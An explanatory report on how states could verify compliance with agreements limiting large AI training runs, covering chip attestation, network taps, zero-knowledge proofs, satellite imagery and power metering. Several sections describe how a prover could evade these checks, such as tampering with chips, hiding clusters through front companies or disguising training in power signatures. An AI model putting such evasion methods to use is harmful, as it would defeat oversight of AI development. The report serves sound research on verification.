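# Combining independent evidence to verify compliance with AI agreements

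## What a verdict on compliance has to establish

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are following its rules. Arms control treaties have depended on it for decades, using inspectors to count missiles and seismometers to record underground explosions. More recently, researchers have asked whether something similar could work for the largest AI systems, which developers train on thousands of specialised chips over several months. States that agreed to limit or disclose such training would each want to know whether the others were complying. Every source of evidence has gaps, so a verdict on compliance has to rest on several sources at once. An owner can tamper with a chip, a power meter may give the same reading for quite different kinds of work, a smuggled chip leaves no accurate customs record, and an employee who knows of a violation may not report it.

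*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND research institute, borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party or body that checks it. Under an international agreement, the prover would usually be a government, answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier could be another government in the agreement, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear forces, or a separate body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

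### The reference case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. It requires each state to declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and forbids any such run that is undeclared or unmonitored. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters (groups of chips under one owner's control that can work on a single task) to keep records that would reveal tampering. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access to a site when the evidence pointed to a breach.

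This agreement is meant to ensure warning, so both states may keep building larger systems as long as neither takes the other by surprise. Daley assumes that each state values this warning more than the chance of a secret lead, and concedes that the assumption fails if one side expects a lead to become permanent. Including only two states is also a simplification, since other countries host chips and rent them out, and a working agreement would need their cooperation.

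Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a stricter agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training itself, along with dangerous AI research. For training runs, much of the verifier's work would be the same under either design, because in both the verifier needs a true account of what the chips did. The designs differ in the test the verifier then applies to that account.

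### Why the verifier counts chips

The threshold in the reference case is a number of arithmetic operations, which nobody can observe from outside a building. Chips are easier to observe, and the computation in a run equals the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the seconds they run. In an invented example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A verifier who knows how many chips of each type a prover holds can set an upper limit on what the prover could have trained. Compute accounting then means checking that the declared uses add up to all the available chip time.

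Chips are a better input for a verifier to count than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has many other uses, and searching for data and algorithms would be far more intrusive because they take up so little physical space. Training at the frontier takes thousands of high-end chips and costs billions of dollars. The chips are specialised and very few companies can make them, so a large stock is difficult to acquire unnoticed or to pass off as something else.

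Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activity that uses thousands of chips over multiple months. Excluding smaller projects protects ordinary users from intrusion but could miss dangerous ones. The scheme also becomes less effective over time. As chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, a given capability needs fewer chips each year, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold back a capability indefinitely.

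Four evidence streams bear on the reference case, an evidence stream being a continuing source of evidence with its own way of observing and its own ways of failing:

- Chip attestation is a cryptographically signed report by a chip about its identity, its software or the work it has run.
- Power and heat measurements indicate how hard a data centre is working, whatever its owner declares.
- Supply-chain records trace who held each chip, and where, from factory to retirement.
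- Insider reports come from employees or contractors with first-hand knowledge of a violation.

Baker and colleagues also consider devices that intercept the data passing between chips, formal interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They sort their methods into six layers and argue that any one layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. But they expect the layers that rely on chips and monitoring devices to remain open to evasion until research and infrastructure advance substantially, and they say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence are. The main reason to combine streams of evidence is currently that each one is weak by itself.

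### Four claims behind the word "compliant"

Checking compliance begins with a declaration, the prover's own report of the AI chips it owns and how it uses them. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier must establish four claims, two about what the prover has declared and two about what it has left out.

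| Claim | How a prover could break it in the reference case | Streams most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are reported truthfully | It reports a large training run as routine service to customers | Attestation; power and heat |
| Declared uses obey the rules | It openly lists a run above the threshold that nobody monitored, and hopes the verifier overlooks it | Attestation; insiders |
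| Known clusters have no undeclared uses | It trains a model on chips that it reported as idle | Power and heat; attestation |
| No hidden clusters exist | It equips a secret data centre through front companies | Supply-chain records; insiders |

These four claims cover every possibility. Any large use of AI chips is either declared or undeclared. A declared use is described truthfully or falsely, and a truthfully described use either obeys the rules or breaks them. An undeclared use takes place either on a cluster the verifier knows about or on one it does not. Together, the four claims rule out a large violation, but a verdict of compliance requires all of them to hold, however good the evidence for any one. For example, perfect attestation from every declared chip would not show whether there was a warehouse of undeclared ones.

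A verification system is therefore about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, a declared breach 90% of the time, secret use of a known cluster 80% of the time and a hidden cluster 30% of the time. A prover who knows those odds and wants to avoid discovery will build the hidden cluster. The system then has about a 30% chance of catching the prover, even if its detection rate for false declarations rises to 99%.

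Baker and colleagues attach two qualifications to this rule. Provers have other concerns besides discovery, and a hidden data centre may be too expensive. A prover could also split a violation across several routes, taking some chip time from a known cluster and some from a hidden one, so that neither part looks large. To leave a margin of safety, the verifier would check declared and undeclared uses each against half the agreed threshold, or a quarter where each of those divides in two. The drawback is that smaller quantities are harder to distinguish from ordinary measurement error.

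### Why the answer is a probability

Verifiers cannot be certain of any of the four claims. They usually work from samples and estimates, and failing to find a hidden cluster does not prove that none exists. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the conclusion as a degree of belief, and mention 90% as a level that a verifier might consider sufficient.

If a verifier is 95% sure of each of the four claims, its confidence that all four are true is between 80% and 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap. The figure is probably closer to 80%, because a prover needs only one way to cheat, so the doubts tend to add up. To be sure of reaching 90% confidence overall, the verifier would need about 97.5% on each claim.

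A recent proposal for company disclosures illustrates how much doubt could remain in practice. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have AI companies log all their computing work and publish how much of it goes to improving capabilities. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. If that error applied to all the computing of a company with 100,000 chips, about 6,000 chips could be doing unexplained work, which would still be "large-scale" by Baker and colleagues' definition.

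Uncertainty produces two kinds of error, missed violations and false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a verifier examines 200 clusters, 10 of which are running undeclared training. Its power monitoring has a detection probability of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of violations, so it flags nine of the ten clusters in violation and misses one. The monitoring also has a false alarm rate of 10%, meaning that it flags 10% of compliant clusters, so it flags 19 of the other 190.

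The verifier now has 28 flags, 19 of them on compliant operators. Only one of the 172 clusters without a flag is in violation. In this example, a clean result is quite reassuring, but a single flag is weak grounds for an accusation, even though a flag is nine times as probable under violation as under compliance (a likelihood ratio of nine to one). The verifier could reduce false alarms by requiring a larger discrepancy before raising a flag, but it would then miss more violations.

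A detection probability also needs a stated time period. If a monthly check has a 20% chance of exposing a secret run, and the monthly results are independent, a four-month run has a 59% chance of being exposed. Much of that chance comes late, when the model is nearly finished. Since the purpose of the reference case is advance warning, discovering a violation after training ends is only a partial success for the verifier.

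### Findings, judgments and decisions

A flag is a technical finding about measurements, for example that a data centre drew 12% more power in March than its declared work can explain. Engineers from both states could in principle agree on that figure and still disagree entirely about what caused it.

Judging compliance also requires weighing the finding alongside all the other evidence, considering innocent explanations such as a faulty meter or an inefficient cooling system, and estimating how likely it is that the prover broke the rules. It may also require determining whether a government was behind the breach or a company acted alone. An inspection can help by improving doubtful evidence, if the parties have agreed on what justifies one. Refusing to cooperate can also count against a prover. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, and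 that nuclear non-proliferation practice allows a presumption that a party that refuses has something to hide.

How to respond to a breach is a political decision. Governments might ask for an explanation, impose sanctions, stop complying themselves, or do nothing because preserving the agreement matters more to them than the breach. Nuclear governance separates this decision from verification. The IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the United Nations Security Council.

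Politics also plays a part much earlier, when governments decide how much doubt they can accept. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected a government's view of how much of that uncertainty it should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that followed later that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspections.

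### The position in December 2026

No agreement like the reference case exists. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks. At a Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these steps limits training runs or gives either state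 a right to check the other's.

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The outline in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) includes checks by independent experts on how developers manage risk, but no limit on computation.

Support for verified limits has come from inside the AI companies too. In July, 1,134 employees of leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to admitting outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and called for coordination among democratic countries and then globally. In November, his *We Must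 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI development, but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Evaluators inside a willing company could check much of what it declares, but they could not rule out a hidden cluster in another country.

Researchers differ somewhat on how close the technology is to being ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concluded that verifying compliance with rules on AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues are more reserved in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). They describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and call for further research and testing before the US and China settle on practical arrangements.

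## What chips can attest about their own use

Attestation comes from the chip itself, so it is the evidence stream closest to the computation. Versions of the hardware features it needs are already common in data centres, where they protect operators and customers against hackers, but it is much less clear that a rival government could rely on them.

### How a chip reports on itself

Attestation uses digital signatures. The chip signs messages with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. The process has five steps:

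1. The manufacturer places a private key in the chip, where the owner should be unable to read or replace it, and keeps a list of the matching public keys.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks the firmware and operating system, and runs them only if an approved party has signed them.
3. The chip computes a measurement of the software it has loaded. The measurement is a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes.
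4. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a report containing that number and the measurement, signed with its private key. The random number stops the owner from passing off an old report as a new one.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's list, and the measurement against a reference value for the approved software.

Google runs a check of this kind inside its own data centres for Private AI Compute, a cloud service that handles users' private data. According to Google's November 2025 brief on the service, as reported in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a machine receives working credentials only after its attestation matches Google's reference values. Google both owns and checks the machines, so the arrangement does not have to withstand an owner who wants to cheat.

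An ordinary report covers the software on the chip, but the verifier in the reference case needs a history of the chip's work. Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, in which chips would sign a statement that a given model came from given code and data. Developers have already released a limited version as open-source software. Certificates are of little use if the prover can withhold unfavorable ones, so secure boot would have to be permanent and load system software that issues a certificate for every job.

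### Testing a model without seeing it

A prover will not want to show its models and code to a rival. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The prover and verifier would first inspect the program that runs the tests on the model. The prover would then supply its model and the verifier its tests, both encrypted. The chip would run the program and sign the result, which might be only "pass" or "fail".

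The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. Chip designers including NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of the feature.

### Checking where a chip is

The same private key can help show where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives four milliseconds after the server sent the number must have come from within 600 kilometres. The true distance is normally much shorter, because signals move more slowly in optical fibre, cables take indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further.

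A prover can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless a copy of the key is somewhere else. The method could therefore confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region, but not which of two neighbouring buildings it is in.

Timing could also work over much shorter distances. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, June 2026) suggests measuring how quickly a server returns data that its owner claims is in its memory. A server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 billionths of a second, whereas fetching the data from another server takes one to two millionths of a second. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that such timing can tell one server's memory from another's.

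### What a valid report supports

A report that passes every check gives the verifier evidence that a chip holding a particular key had loaded software with a particular measurement, and that it signed the report after the verifier sent the random number. A workload certificate would also provide evidence that the chip produced a given result from given code and data.

This evidence doesn't cover undeclared chips, and Baker and colleagues describe one way to address this. Manufacturers could build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive signed permission, which the verifier would grant based on workload certificates, so a hidden cluster would soon become useless. But the verifier would first have to find the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps the older clusters whose chips have no such lock. A verifier that can withhold permission could also shut down another country's data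 centres, and one proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve any refusal.

A valid signature also cannot show that the hardware is trustworthy. It shows only that something with the key signed the report, and the chip's maker could have kept a copy of the key. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that confidential computing requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer and in how they manage keys. It would be hard for China to place that trust in NVIDIA, or for the United States to place it in Huawei.

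Finally, knowing which software ran doesn't establish that the job obeyed the rules. The same training program can produce a small model or one far above the threshold. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 chips performed 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total, but only 3 × 10²¹ each. No single chip's report would look unusual, so the verifier would have to link the certificates and add up the operations. It would also need to establish what the code and data really were, which is difficult if the prover has disguised them.

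### Protecting the hardware

Researchers with physical access to current chips have defeated the chips' protections. In the reference case, the prover owns the building, so the verifier has to assume the prover has such access.

The usual reply is to protect the chips from outside as well. Seals on server cases can show that somebody has opened them, cameras can record who handled the equipment, and inspectors can take apart a random sample of machines. Cankaya would also monitor everyone who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, using guards of diverse backgrounds if necessary. Even so, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable state has not tampered with a chip. Some alterations made during manufacture are nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

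These measures can still deter a prover who wants to keep a violation secret. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of discovery, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Even a fairly modest chance of discovery might deter a state that would lose a valuable agreement if caught.

Baker and colleagues see deeper problems in using the same chip to do the work and to report on it. Chip companies compete on speed, and security features can make a chip slower or delay its release. Most hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips would cost $120 billion. They acknowledge, though, that existing features may turn out to be secure enough.

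### Recording traffic outside the chip

The alternative is to put monitoring in separate devices, which engineers can keep simple and both sides can examine. Operators could add these to existing data centres. A network tap, for instance, copies the data on a cable. Baker and colleagues would place taps between server racks, between servers or possibly between individual chips, then compare a sample of the traffic with what the declared work should produce.

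Cankaya's design relies on each side checking the other's equipment, and aims to work without any digital device that both states have to trust. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build such devices and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Its taps sit on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside. Each tap computes hashes of the passing traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the full records, with a list of what each stretch of traffic was for. The hashes keep the contents secret but commit the prover to the records, because any later change would produce a different hash.

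The verifier can ask about a random sample of records at any later date. The prover feeds the originals into a sealed-off auditing system inside its own data centre, where computers check them against the hashes, rerun the work and compare the outputs. Cankaya recommends at least three separate computing systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, with no result leaving until they agree. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, called a trusted cluster, in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers and the prover controls what leaves the room.

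Inference (running a finished model) is easier to monitor than training. An inference group can be as small as a few hundred chips, and its input and output text crosses the group's boundary. In training, the most useful traffic stays inside the cluster, so the verifier would need either one boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its internal cables, which carry far more data. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping all communication between chips would require redesigning or modifying advanced hardware, some of which manufacturers package with the AI chip.

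### How much checking is enough

Random sampling limits how much work the verifier has to re-run. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance does not depend on the size of the data centre, so a large operator needs no more checks than a small one with the same percentage of false records. The first two columns below come from Cankaya's figures. The third applies them to a fleet of 200,000 chips, assuming false records take up the same share of chips as of records.

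| Records checked, all clean | Largest false share still plausible (95% confidence) | Equivalent number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5,900 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1,980 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 200 |

A few hundred checks could miss nearly 2,000 chips doing something else, which is close to the scale that matters in the reference case, while a few thousand checks could miss very few.

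This arithmetic assumes that all work leaves a record and that a check always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might fabricate results for training that never happened, and that catching this requires further tests. Unrecorded work would have to be detected another way, for example through power use.

Re-running work is also technically difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two runs of the same model may therefore produce different text even if the prover is honest. Cankaya's solution is for the prover to record everything that affects the rounding, including the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and how many requests each chip handled together. Cankaya has exactly reproduced outputs from a small model, Qwen3 4B, using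 an emulator that has not yet been optimised for speed.

### What exists in December 2026

The available methods have different tradeoffs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes trusted hardware as fast but dependent on its maker, and replaying saved stages of training as needing little computing but giving only statistical assurance. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret data involved. It requires neither trusted hardware nor a second run by the verifier, but producing it takes a lot of computing.

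The time needed to prove a model's computation has fallen quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) by a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 2.5 tokens per second. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves a specific model produced a specific reply. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a newer chip. The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

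Proving a reply with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. The developers wrote a formal proof that the protocol is sound, but they do not guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match.

An overhead of 72 times would be too high for proving every reply but is manageable for a sample. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove roughly 9,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the formula above would put the false share at no more than about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development.

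FlashProve covers inference, but the reference case concerns training. Lui (2026) explains the difference in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Establishing that all monitored chips were running only permitted models would support a complete pause on training. Checking that training stays within a limit is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. The reference case allows monitored runs above the threshold, so it needs the harder check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) takes a step toward this with AFTUNE, which applies commitments and random sampling to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

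Attestation by the chips themselves is hard to use at large scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that it needs more research before regulators could use it on AI chips. The review repeats an earlier finding that confidential computing did not work across several AI chips, and notes that NVIDIA had suggested adding this capability in its next generation. The AViD summary, from May, describes current versions as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

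Nobody has built the full retrofit system, though some of its parts are already sold commercially. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 commercial devices to tap and record its Frankfurt trading network. Securing taps against a hostile state is a separate task. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway that would hash all traffic and block hidden messages. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Engineers still have to establish whether simple optical taps work at the speeds of the cables inside AI clusters.

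The designs are also changing quickly. Cankaya now calls version 0.2 of the retrofit proposal outdated, having underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs would become practical. These proofs could remove the need for the sealed-off auditing system. But a treaty signed today could not use any of these designs at scale. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training would currently mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

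### Innocent reasons for a failed report

A failed check could have many causes besides cheating. The likely ones include:

- **Maintenance.** A chip that technicians have switched off sends no report, and its replacement has a key that may not yet be on the verifier's list.
- **Firmware updates.** New firmware changes the measurement, so reports fail until the verifier adds a new reference value.
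- **Hardware faults.** A cosmic ray can flip a single bit in a stored record, after which the hash no longer matches.
- **Network trouble.** An outage stops reports from arriving, and congestion makes a chip seem farther away than it is.
- **Poor records.** If the prover logs the wrong software version, an honest job may give a different output when the verifier runs it again.
- **The verifier's own errors.** The software that evaluates the evidence can misjudge an unusual case.

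Even rare faults matter when the verifier makes thousands of checks. Suppose one honest record in 1,000 fails by accident. A verifier who checks 3,000 records from a compliant prover will see three failures on average, and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If another 0.1% of the records were false, that chance would rise to 99.8%. The likelihood ratio for "at least one failure" is therefore only about 1.05, which is almost no evidence that the prover cheated. The verifier would need to consider how many checks failed, and whether the failures came from the same machines or the same weeks.

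Nobody has measured the retrofit system's false alarm rate, and Cankaya wants testing to identify the typical false alarms and their causes before anyone relies on it. The system will deter much less if a prover can blame every failure on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or intent, but has not worked out the steps.

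## What power and heat measurements can show

Every operation a chip performs uses electricity, and nearly all of that electricity leaves the building as heat. A verifier can measure both with its own instruments, so this evidence does not depend on a key inside the prover's chips or on the company that made them.

Power and heat measurements can help verifiers search for hidden clusters by locating data centres from outside and estimating their size. Verifiers can also meter a known site to check whether the declared work explains the power it draws.

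### Finding and sizing a site from outside

In satellite photographs with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, a trained analyst can often recognise a large data centre by its equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the usual signs: a wide hall with a pale, flat roof; electrical substations; gas turbines with round exhaust stacks; rows of backup generators; and cooling towers with large fans on top. The study applies the list to two sites.

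The developer Khazna was building a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts (MW). Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork seemed to be nearing completion only in August. The images show why a verifier would want a source other than the operator, though they do not prove that Khazna lied, because it may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

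The other site is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI has about 200,000 AI chips. Colossus is a useful test of size estimates because the local utility has published figures for its power supply. The utility reported that one substation had a capacity of 150 MW. Another substation looked about the same size from above, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's plan to deliver a further 150 MW in autumn 2025.

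Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks more than a dozen large data centres, estimates their power capacity from their cooling equipment. Its researchers count the chillers and cooling towers, work out how much heat these could remove, and infer how much power the site could use. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. Analysts cannot see how fast the fans turn, so Epoch has to assume typical performance. Some Amazon data centres may show no clear cooling equipment. Even an accurate estimate would give only the site's capacity, not the power it was using on a given day.

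Photographs are most useful during construction, when the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Once a site opens, little changes on the outside. Photographs also work much better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one, because the buildings can be too generic to pick out. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images cannot show the chips, but defends them as a way to check construction and roughly estimate capacity.

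According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints and received approval for 15 permanent ones in July. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

These were ordinary photographs, which show that a turbine is present but not whether it is running. Infrared cameras record heat and could help to determine that. In March 2026, the commercial imaging company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Heat from roofs, chillers and substations would probably be visible at that resolution, but the study leaves testing this to future research.

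### From megawatts to chips

A verifier can estimate a site's chip count by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the cooling. At Colossus, 300 MW for 200,000 chips comes to 1.5 kW per chip. At that ratio, Epoch's range of 200 to 500 MW would imply 133,000 to 333,000 chips.

A meter on the incoming cable would give a much better figure for the power, but the verifier would still have to work out what the power was doing:

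number of chips = site power ÷ (cooling overhead × power per chip at full load × average load)

Suppose a site draws 100 MW on average, and each chip, with its share of the server, needs 1.2 kW at full load (both numbers are invented). The estimated number of chips at the site then depends on two things the meter does not measure.

| | Low count | Middle count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling overhead (total power ÷ computing power) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
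| Average load (share of full power) | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Chips | 56,000 | 83,000 | 126,000 |

The highest count is more than twice the lowest, even with a perfectly accurate meter. Separate meters on the racks would remove most of the cooling from the calculation, and an inspector could confirm the type of chip. The average load is harder to determine because it depends on the work the chips are doing.

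### Compute accounting with a power meter

Baker and colleagues would account for compute at a known site by re-running a sample of the work and using power meters to help estimate how much work was done in total. Operators could add these meters, like network taps, to existing data centres. But researchers still need reliable ways to predict how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw.

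The link between energy and computation is fairly simple on paper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide the energy that a meter records into three parts:

E = (r₁ × C₁) + (r₂ × C₂) + E₀

Here E is the total energy, which the verifier gets by adding up the power over time. C₁ is the number of declared operations, and C₂ is the number of hidden ones. The energy per operation is r₁ for declared work and r₂ for hidden work. E₀ is the overhead, meaning the energy used by everything else, such as idle circuits and cooling. Rearranging the formula gives the hidden work:

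C₂ = (E − E₀ − r₁C₁) ÷ r₂

The verifier measures E, and knows C₁ if it has confirmed the declared work by other means. It has to estimate the rest.

Those estimates are the weak point because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying, and its voltage, all of which the prover controls. On an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, operations in a common 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule each. Even if a verifier knew that the chip had used 20 million joules on these operations, it could have done anywhere from 0.9 × 10¹⁹ to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them.

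A dishonest prover could run its declared work more cheaply than the verifier expects and spend the saved energy on something else. Kimpson and colleagues tested this, and fitted in hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy that an honest run might use. They calculated an upper limit of 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Each further thing the verifier knows or can assume lowers the limit:

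| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under the same conditions | 34% |
| Also that any hidden work resembles two language-model workloads the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

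The lower limits depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Unless the verifier knows the prover's clock speed, re-running the work leaves the limit near 100%, and no method of confirming that speed from outside is ready for use. The researchers also took their readings from the energy counters inside A100 chips, not from an external meter, and they leave open how to extend the calculation to a whole site.

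A chip fully occupied with confirmed work has no time for anything else, whatever its power reading. Power readings leave the most doubt when chips are partly idle, so an operator that keeps its chips busy and can prove what they were doing would be much easier to clear.

### Telling training from inference

Power readings can also indicate what kind of work is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. They switch at the same time, so the whole site's power use rises and falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, during which power use across the data centre fluctuated by tens of megawatts. Chips that serve customers handle separate requests, so their power use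 is less likely to rise and fall together.

Several experiments from 2026 tried to identify training from measurements on individual chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, summarises two that each trained a classifier on labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp measured electric current and reached 97% accuracy on families of models that their classifier had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip, but they used the chips' own readings, which a prover might falsify. Both classifiers did worse when training was disguised in some unfamiliar ways. Detection fell as low as 43% for Rahman and Tajdari and 48% for Gargiulo and Kulp, who raised theirs back to at least 98% by adding another test.

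Kimpson's monitor instead learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of training. On one NVIDIA H200 chip running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

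That false alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was active for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. It may also be too high for a large site. If 10,000 chips each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day.

The monitor also needs to learn from a recording that contains only the declared work. If the prover trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Recordings from a single day are also unreliable. In one check, a monitor that learned from them wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of declared work on other days. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be undeclared.

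Fitting a probe to every chip would be a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole facility could be enough. Their program searches the power record for the once-a-second cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so electricity bills and hourly grid data are too coarse.

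Only one of the eight disguises they tried was effective. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the program still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale trials, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%. A prover would need extra chip time for this, so compute accounting could also expose the run.

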